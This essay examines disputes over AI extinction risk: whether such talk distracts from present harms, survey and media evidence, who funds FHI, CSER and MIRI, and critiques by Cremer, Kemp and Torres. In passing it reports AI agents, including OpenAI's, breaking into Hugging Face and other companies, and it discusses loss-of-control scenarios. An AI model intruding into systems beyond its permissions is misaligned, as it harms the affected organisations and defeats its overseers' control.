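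Even if attention is limited, talk of extinction distracts from present AI harms only if it takes attention that people would otherwise have given to those harms, rather than to unrelated subjects such as tax policy. A hypothetical committee might hold four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If warnings about extinction alarmed its members into holding ten, four of them on extinction, present harms would get six hearings, two more than before. If the committee instead kept to four hearings and gave two to extinction, present harms would lose half their hearings.

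More generally, if total attention to AI grows by a factor g, present harms lose attention only when extinction takes a share larger than

1 − 1/g.

If attention to AI doubles, extinction has to take more than half of it before anyone hears less about bias.

### Whether companies promote the subject to escape regulation

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender go further in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They accuse corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They say the real threats include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay workers. They call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President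 Biden in the summer of 2023 toothless.

This is a claim about motives, and it could be false even if talk of extinction does distract people. Some evidence fits it. Leading executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company may well prefer rules for future machines to rules for its current data and products.

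But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence long before OpenAI existed, and MIRI wants governments to stop the companies' most important work. The companies also disagree with each other. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, complained that speculation about the future was distracting from more immediate problems. A firm that wants to avoid strict rules for powerful models has just as good a motive to make that complaint.

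Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, answered Nature's editors in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. For a disaster that threatens eight billion lives, he suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk of one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per airline flight. He thinks Nature's editors could not possibly have had the expertise to rule out a danger that leading AI scientists take seriously.

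Price is right that nobody should dismiss the danger on so little evidence. His principle is less useful for deciding how much attention it deserves. At his limit of one in ten million, the expected loss is

8 × 10^9 × 10^-7 = 800 lives,

which present uses of AI could plausibly match. The danger therefore deserves a hearing well before it deserves most of the hearings. Someone who puts the chance at 1% expects 80 million deaths and will want to divide the time very differently.

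### Three survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of the distraction objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They conducted three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

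Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three of them saw five headlines with short introductions, one group reading about AI's threats to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

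Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The first two rows use a 1–5 scale and the last two use a 1–10 scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
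| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Testing many hypotheses will turn up some effects by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi, who had registered 69 in advance, corrected for this. After the correction, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were statistically significant. Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction and, in one study, also slightly more worried about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

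The fall of 0.42 points in the second study is the only result that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, and did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's margin of error, estimated from its p-value, includes a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale but not one of 0.4. The second study asked each participant about a single immediate harm and the third asked about all of them, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence against a large effect on individuals is therefore good, but a small effect remains possible.

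Concern also differs from attention. A person can rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten, but the time they spend reading about one is unavailable for the other. Rankings make people choose between risks, and Hoes and Gilardi collected some, but their article concentrates on ratings. Reading five headlines once is also a weak approximation of months of news coverage.

The larger gap in the survey evidence concerns institutions. An editor may worry about biased hiring software as much as ever and still give the front page to extinction. A legislator may do the same with a hearing, and a foundation's staff with a grant. Surveys of public worry would not capture these decisions. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* when she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the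 expense of alertness to present ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, takes a similar view. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

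For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and reviewed earlier research. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want a halt to AI have more reason to worry about their message than campaigners against bias do.

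### What happened to attention after 2023

Extinction became a mainstream subject between late March and the end of May 2023, when the pause letter came out, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. If attention were a fixed quantity, interest in present harms should have dropped at about that time.

Google searches mostly show no such drop. People searched for critics such as Gebru and Bender, and for organisations such as the AI Now Institute, about as often as before or more often. A simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, which accounts for general interest in AI, gives mixed results. When interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation (a measure of usual variation), searches for copyright fall by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rise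 by 0.3. Most of the other effects are too small to distinguish from zero.

The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which can't be quite true. If a copyright lawsuit made the news in a month when extinction got little attention, the result would look like evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Searches for a critic's name are also a poor measure of concern about the harm she studies, since some people will have looked her up because she was arguing about extinction.

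Grants to some of the critics grew. The Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the yearly rate from $114,000 to about $443,000. The foundation's yearly rate for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, but did not say over how many years. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may predate the alarm about extinction, and grants to a few well-known organisations are weak evidence about funding for the rest of the field.

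The political record is more divided. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic dangers, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, by contrast, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects close to extinction, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those governments and bodies do deal with them.

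Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament, and that Yoshua Bengio, who shares the concern, was later chosen to chair a working group on the code of practice for AI developers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords, by contrast, called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated, while accepting that nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

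Studies of the press give a better idea of how much attention each kind of AI risk gets. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles and sorted these effects into six categories. Societal risks came first, followed by legal risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones.

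If the categories don't overlap, the fifth-largest category can't hold more than a fifth of the total. By the formula above, a share of one fifth would reduce coverage of other harms only if total AI coverage had grown by less than 25%. Several earlier studies that Allaham and colleagues cite found a sharp increase in AI coverage, so the press almost certainly published more about present harms than before. But paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading about three quarters of the articles they had selected, and a count doesn't distinguish prominent articles from obscure ones. The count also averages over almost three years, so extinction may have dominated coverage for a few weeks.

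The ranking depends on how researchers define the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) puts environmental and socioeconomic risks in one category, which gets the most coverage. Right-leaning outlets in the study wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harm. An editor's politics may therefore have more influence than talk of extinction on which present harms readers hear about.

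Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic, has changed his mind about this objection. AI Snake Oil, the newsletter he co-writes, responded to the pause letter with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. When the Zurich experiments came out, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had thought so for over a year. He distinguishes fears about individual opinions from fears about the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks the evidence has supported neither. In his view, campaigners for safety and campaigners for ethics have often benefited from each other's work since the executive order, without wanting to cooperate.

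*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the blog post that reports Narayanan's change of mind, makes the opposite complaint. Its author thinks the word "safety" has become so unpopular with the Trump administration, through its association with AI ethics, that it is hard to get officials to listen to warnings about extinction, although they engage willingly once someone has the chance to explain. A reader recalls that Yudkowsky has also complained that smaller modern issues derail work on the danger that AI kills everyone. Hoes and Gilardi's data are relevant to part of this complaint, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential ones too. But their article's regressions cover only the effects of the extinction headlines, and a survey of the public could not show what officials listen to.

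### Attempts to dissolve the divide

Some researchers think the two sides have misunderstood what they disagree about. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them through their shared interest in AI. A year later, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre and CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that each side needs the other. Today's policies and collaborations may limit later choices, so people who worry about the distant future should care about present rules. People who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

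Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the labels apart. Carina Prunkl worked at FHI and Jess Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre. They found that people who say "near-term" or "long-term" may be talking about any of four things:

- how advanced the AI is
- how far in the future its effects lie
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they are

Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, a court may use a simple program to set bail, and the resulting inequality may last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such long-term effects of present technology because these belonged to neither camp.

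Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of people talking past each other. In a 2016 response to Bostrom, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

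Clearer terms would expose the remaining disagreements, but they can't remove them. Someone who thinks people should help the worst off first will still choose to study injustice, and someone who expects rapid progress in AI will still think preparation is urgent. The boundary between the camps has also moved since 2020. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm was immediate and certain, but it was also a small example of the loss of control that MIRI fears.

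*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two camps' concerns by proposing that present harms can make other existential risks worse, even without a superintelligent machine. For example, fabricated videos could mislead leaders during a nuclear crisis, and surveillance software could help make a dictatorship permanent. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe that builds up in this way "accumulative", in contrast to a "decisive" one caused by a single takeover.

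The effect would not have to be large to matter. If misinformation made a full-scale nuclear war 10% more likely, it would add half a percentage point to Toby Ord's 5% estimate, a large increase by this field's standards. But the 10% figure is invented and the 2022 paper contains no estimates, so the argument shows a possible route to catastrophe but not how likely it is.

It also protects only some of the people the critics have in mind. A man arrested because of faulty face recognition suffers a serious wrong, but his arrest is unlikely to contribute to extinction. If funders cared about present harms only as steps towards catastrophe, they would have no reason to help him. DAIR's authors would probably see that as the same neglect, even if the justification were better.

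### Where the remedies agree and where they conflict

People can support the same law for different reasons. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, recommends what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the parties agree on a practical rule without settling the underlying principles. A novelist may want companies to disclose their training data so that she can ask for payment, while a safety researcher wants the same disclosure to see whether a model has learned about pathogens.

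Several measures could address both present harms and extinction risk. DAIR's authors and the Future of Life Institute both wanted ways to tell AI-generated media from authentic media. Independent testing, reports of serious incidents and legal liability for developers would cover fraud as well as escaped agents. Brauner and Chan argue more generally in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Gebru herself signed a joint statement with researchers from Google DeepMind in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future ones.

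The two concerns conflict over other measures. Many people who study bias want companies to release their models so that outsiders can examine them and small firms can compete. People who fear a catastrophe often want companies to withhold the most capable models, because nobody can recall a model after its release. MIRI's proposed halt would do nothing about the harms of existing applications, and enforcing it would give a few governments more of the concentrated power that DAIR objects to.

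The scope of a law can also favour one side. If a law applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, it won't cover a small program that rejects job applicants because of their race. If it applies only to particular uses, such as hiring and policing, it won't cover a powerful system that a company is still testing in private. A legislature can pass both kinds of law, but it then needs inspectors for both, and their time is limited.

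Seats on the committees that advise governments are limited. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told Nature that open letters from industry leaders draw boundaries around who counts as an expert. If a specialist in superintelligence takes one of twelve seats on a committee, there is one fewer for someone like a content moderator or a wrongly arrested man. Reserving some seats for people harmed by AI systems would meet much of this complaint without requiring anyone to stop talking about extinction.

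## Who sets the priorities: donors, founders and dissenters

People decide which dangers deserve attention when they serve on advisory committees, give money, hire staff and choose what to publish. Some of the sharpest criticism of how they do this in existential-risk research has come from people employed at FHI and CSER.

### Who pays

The table lists some of the largest and earliest gifts and grants to the three organisations.

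| Recipient | Year | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | 2012 | Jaan Tallinn | about $200,000 |
| FHI and CSER jointly | 2015 | Future of Life Institute, mostly from Elon Musk | $1.5 million |
| FHI | 2015 | European Research Council | about €2 million |
| FHI | 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $2.0 million |
| FHI | 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $12.1 million |
| MIRI | 2016–2020 | Open Philanthropy, in four grants | $14.6 million |
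| MIRI | 2021 | An anonymous cryptocurrency donor | $15.6 million |
| MIRI | 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | $4.4 million |

MIRI depends most on technology fortunes. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook. The two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 added up to more than Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in the previous five years. MIRI's earlier supporters included the investor Peter Thiel and many small donors. Research councils have not been among its main funders.

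FHI had a wider mix of funders. It began in an Oxford school funded by James Martin, a computing consultant and author, and later received public money from the European Research Council. But most of FHI's money in the table came from one foundation. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) likewise put Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute at over $14 million.

CSER relied more on academic charities. Tallinn's gift helped start it, but the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which supports research on large scientific and philosophical questions, paid for an early project on managing extreme technological risks. The £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust went to the sister centre on AI. Neither charity belongs to the effective altruism movement, so CSER could seek funding elsewhere if the movement's donors disliked its work.

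A big funder can influence even organisations it doesn't fund. Cremer and Kemp added up Open Philanthropy's grants to December 2021 and found $37 million for global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $196 million for risks from AI, not all of them existential. FHI received about 4% of that $332 million total. A researcher on a two-year contract at Cambridge may well need their next job to be at one of the organisations that received the rest.

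### Tallinn as founder and investor

Tallinn co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute and was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. He therefore pays for warnings about advanced AI while standing to profit from companies that build it. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Without naming Tallinn, Crary (2024) complained that longtermists' funders were rushing to build artificial general intelligence while insisting that it was a key existential risk.

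The worry is that such a donor has a financial interest in what researchers find. Someone with shares in Anthropic gains if people believe that AI is immensely powerful, that careful companies can manage it, and that governments should impose rules that careful companies can meet more easily than their rivals. The donor would lose money if people concluded that nobody should build it.

Tallinn's public record doesn't fit this very well. He signed the 2023 pause letter, which applied to Anthropic too. The Future of Life Institute has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic's business. CSER didn't become an AI institute either, as only about a quarter of its publications in 2019–22 concerned AI. Still, a researcher who hopes for a grant from Tallinn may hesitate to criticise Anthropic, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

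Tallinn has said that his investments displace money from people who care less about safety and let him raise his concerns with the people who build AI. The two reasons are hard to combine. If Anthropic could easily have found another investor, Tallinn did little to speed it up, but the company also had little reason to listen to him. The more it needed his money, the more influence he had, but the more he helped to create another competitor in the race. He has acknowledged some of this, welcoming Anthropic's focus on safety while describing its founding as a form of proliferation.

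He also gives a lot of money away, which makes simple greed a poor explanation of his behaviour. But his giving doesn't remove the conflict, because if his shares rise in value and he donates the proceeds, he gains more say over which research takes place.

### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, published *Democratising Risk* on 28 December 2021. They criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that it is worth exploring ways of living beyond the human, such as greatly extended lives or minds that run on computers.

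Together, these views imply that a technologically advanced future could hold enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent this. Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", so a writer can fit it without holding every part. They find it in Bostrom's papers and, in varying degrees, in popular books such as *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. To show its influence, they counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk, against 24 for one of the few papers proposing an alternative. Citing a paper does not necessarily mean agreeing with it, and Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom themselves.

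Cremer and Kemp first object to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which treats permanent failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe. Under this definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would belong in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find that absurd, which is a good reason to study extinction separately from stagnation, as Cremer and Kemp recommend.

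Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the underlying values. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. That survey is weak evidence about existential-risk researchers, since it did not sample them. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but say it is dangerous to rely on one such view to make decisions for everybody.

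Ord tried to avoid choosing a particular vision of the future. He defined an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and proposed that people first make themselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp think this gets the order wrong, because people can't identify every threat to their potential before they know what it is. A transhumanist would count a permanent ban on altering human biology as a disaster, while someone else would welcome it. Cremer and Kemp concede that the objection matters much less for an asteroid strike, which would rule out almost any future people might choose.

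### How the field assesses risk

Existential-risk researchers often begin with a list of hazards and ask which of them could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp prefer the methods of climate science and disaster research, which also cover how vulnerable and exposed people are and what harm their response might do. Their example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying might look safe in itself, but if a war or a solar storm stopped it for long enough, the warming it had hidden would arrive quickly. A researcher who assessed the spraying and the war separately would miss the worst outcome.

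They think the search for a single cause of extinction also favours speculative dangers, because it is easier to imagine a complete story about an unbuilt machine than about climate change, where data limit what a researcher can plausibly claim. This criticism was strong in 2021 but is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real companies, although the step from there to human extinction is still speculative.

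Expected value causes further trouble when the numbers are extreme. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 10^18 happy days in exchange for a wallet. Suppose the victim puts the chance that this is true at one in 10^15. The offer is then worth

10^18 × 10^-15 = 1,000 happy days,

so he should hand over the wallet. The stranger can always promise more if the victim becomes more sceptical. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold, below which researchers would ignore a danger. This would protect a research budget from the wizard, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and a low-probability danger such as an asteroid might fall on the wrong side of it.

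Cremer and Kemp also asked why researchers who expected AI to be so dangerous recommended building it safely instead of delaying or banning it. They noticed that the field was more willing to stop risky experiments in biology, and suspected that AI got special treatment because it was central to the field's idea of utopia. They questioned why speeding up some technologies and slowing others would be easier than a ban. They cited weather warfare as a precedent. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed such work.

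MIRI and the Future of Life Institute have since adopted a remedy that Cremer and Kemp accused the field of ignoring, so part of this complaint no longer holds. The precedent of weather weapons helps their case only a little, because few states depended on those weapons, whereas companies already earn billions from AI.

### Emergency powers in humanity's name

Fear of extinction could also lead governments to take dangerous measures. Cremer and Kemp use the term "stomp reflex" for the tendency of rulers to respond to a threat by tightening their own control. Their main example is the nuclear age, when the United States gave the president alone the power to start a nuclear war and built a vast system of secrecy that may not have made anyone safer.

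They worry that existential-risk researchers supply justifications for this. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered what people could do if somebody invented a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. One possibility was for everybody to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor with help from AI. A defender can say that Bostrom was exploring a hypothetical case. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published in a policy journal, listed policy implications, and presented the idea in popular talks and articles. That seems a fair reply, since an official who believes such a weapon is coming could ignore the caveats and require people to wear the tags.

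Hobson and Corry (2023) extended the worry to relations between states, asking in *Global Policy* whether "existential security" would produce collective action or legitimise "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Because states are unequal, anyone who claims to speak for the species does so from a particular position in the world. People have also committed a good deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilisation.

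MIRI's proposed agreement would give the United States and China the largest say over what everyone else may build. Other governments, such as Kenya's, could reasonably suspect that the rules would suit those two countries. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, and most states without nuclear weapons joined it because they preferred it to a world with more nuclear weapons. Hobson and Corry's warning is a strong reason to give weaker states a vote, publish the evidence and set an expiry date for the agreement. It doesn't show that states should do nothing, since that would leave the same decisions to a few companies.

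Cremer and Kemp want to make the field more democratic. They propose that researchers state their moral assumptions, recruit colleagues with different backgrounds and beliefs, and submit policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than groups of similar experts, and they point to citizens' assemblies on climate that recommended ambitious measures. The public has good reason to want protection from catastrophes because it would bear the risk.

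Citizens can be badly wrong about risk. Germany's faster exit from nuclear power had wide public support, even though it led to more air pollution. Future people also can't attend an assembly. These problems suggest giving assemblies good evidence and a chance to revise their decisions, rather than leaving the decisions to a few philosophers, who also make mistakes and are harder to remove.

### Torres and the waves of the field

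Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported existential-risk research, attacks its goals in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres writes that longtermists' idea of humanity's potential involves subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humans with a superior "posthuman" species, colonising the universe and filling computers with simulated people. On this reading, someone who asks the public to protect "our potential" is asking people to support a future that many of them would hate.

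Tallinn had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. In the essay, Torres attributes the remark to the influence of longtermism and notes that FHI received large sums from both Tallinn and Musk. Tallinn's claim is defensible under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Torres is right that it becomes callous if people conclude from it that a disaster that kills hundreds of millions can wait. CSER did not draw that conclusion, as Kemp's work on *Climate Endgame* shows.

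Several replies accuse Torres of confusing a broad view with its most extreme version. In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Balwit (2021) argued that transhumanism, expansion into space and total utilitarianism are not inherent to longtermism. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres* agreed, but admitted that some early proponents overemphasised the techno-utopian side. In *Response to Torres’ “The Case Against Longtermism”*, Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER, accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argued that newer accounts, above all Ord's, escape them.

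Balwit is correct that it is logically consistent to want to protect distant generations out of duty to them without wanting to create trillions of digital minds. Belfield's defence of Ord is less complete. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord still discusses expansion into space at length in the last chapter of *The Precipice*, and that he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe. Someone who values freedom or equality more than technological progress might want an argument for counting it as one.

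In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres answered that Balwit was an FHI researcher and was therefore defending her boss's views. Her job is a reason to check her argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false. Cremer was also affiliated with FHI when she criticised Bostrom, so an affiliation there didn't determine what a person would write.

Torres has also written a calmer history with Beard, which divides the field into three waves. The first, which began with Bostrom's 2002 paper, was openly transhumanist and techno-utopian. The second drew on longtermism and effective altruism. In the third, researchers have worked with people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The waves overlap, and people from each are still working. This helps explain why critics and defenders often seem to describe different fields. Torres's strongest criticisms apply to the first wave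 and, with some adjustment, to the second, while much of CSER's work, including its theme on global justice, belongs to the third.

### Pressure not to publish

Cremer and Kemp say that publishing *Democratising Risk* was hard on them. Senior colleagues told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism might make it impossible to get money from the movement's funders, including Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear was justified.

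The story became starker as others retold it. *The good delusion* (2022), an article in the Economist's magazine *1843*, said they had been told their institutions might lose funding and had been advised not to publish at all. At least one reader took this to mean that funders had made a threat, but changed their mind after seeing the original account. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* alleges that several senior figures tried to stop the paper. Its author also thinks that grant-makers have very similar backgrounds and opinions, and that they fund few deep critiques.

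A warning from a worried colleague can have the same effect as a threat. If researchers believe that criticism will end their careers, some will keep quiet even if the funder would happily have paid them. Open Philanthropy could be entirely tolerant of criticism and still never find out what these researchers would have said. *How democratic is effective altruism really*, written by someone who used to be closely involved in the movement, makes a similar complaint about its growing reliance on large donors and resistance to dissent.

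Still, the effective altruism movement can evidently tolerate criticism in print. Although others wanted to stop their paper, Cremer and Kemp thank almost two dozen reviewers for improving it. Cremer and Kemp (2024) also published a new version as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which two CSER researchers edited. In 2022, effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their ideas. It is harder to say whether the movement funds criticism that would redirect its money.

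Cremer wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that by 2021 she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense". She also proposed changing how effective altruists make decisions so that a few people would hold less power. The main objection is summed up in the title of one reply, which the podcast Critiques of EA lists beside its interview with Cremer and Kemp: "The EA community does not own its donors' money". That is true, and a donor who loses control may give less. But donors can agree to limits. Someone who endows a university chair does not normally choose the professor, and a donor who cares about finding the truth has reason to accept a similar rule for research on extinction.

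### Did the money change the conclusions?

Funders could produce a field that agrees with them without changing anyone's mind. In an invented population of 1,000 scholars, 100 think AI could well cause human extinction. If 18% of these worried scholars and 2% of the others apply to a new institute, it receives 18 applications from each group. If the hiring panel prefers the worried applicants two to one, they fill two thirds of the posts, though worried scholars make up a tenth of the population.

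A critic would need more evidence to show that money altered conclusions. The most direct would be drafts that changed after a funder objected, or a researcher who lost a grant because of a result. Medical researchers have compared many drug trials and found that those funded by manufacturers favour the manufacturer's product more often. A similar comparison would be difficult for existential risk research, because there are few comparable studies and the same donors have funded so many of them.

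A funder could run a better test by choosing at random among borderline applications and asking all the applicants to estimate the risk from AI before the decision and again five years later. If the funded researchers moved towards the funder's view and the others did not, the grants had some effect. The funded researchers might simply have learned something because they had time to study the subject. Comparing them with researchers funded by a body that has no view on AI, such as a research council, would help to separate learning from a wish to please the funder.

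There is decent evidence so far that money influenced what FHI studied, because the income that followed *Superintelligence* helped the institute move further into AI. The large share of effective altruists among the field's scholars is also a reason to suspect selection, though some of that must be self-selection, because people who fear extinction are the most likely to want to study it.

The evidence that donors changed findings is much weaker. Cremer and Kemp observe that techno-utopian ideas seem to resonate with key funders, citing essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, but they do not test whether grants altered anyone's results. Several cases count against a strong effect. David Thorstad criticised the argument that preventing extinction has astronomical value while he worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded. MIRI accepted millions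 of dollars from the same foundation and now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, which would hurt Anthropic, a company in which the foundation's main donor invested. Kemp stayed at CSER after his paper with Cremer came out and published on climate.

These are the people who spoke up, however, and any papers that others were too nervous to write would not appear in the record. Selection alone also affects how much to trust the field. When most researchers at an institute say that AI is the greatest danger facing humanity, outsiders learn fairly little from their agreement, since many of them took the job because they believed this. Outsiders learn more when someone hired for that belief gives it up, or when a specialist in another subject, paid by somebody else, comes to share it.
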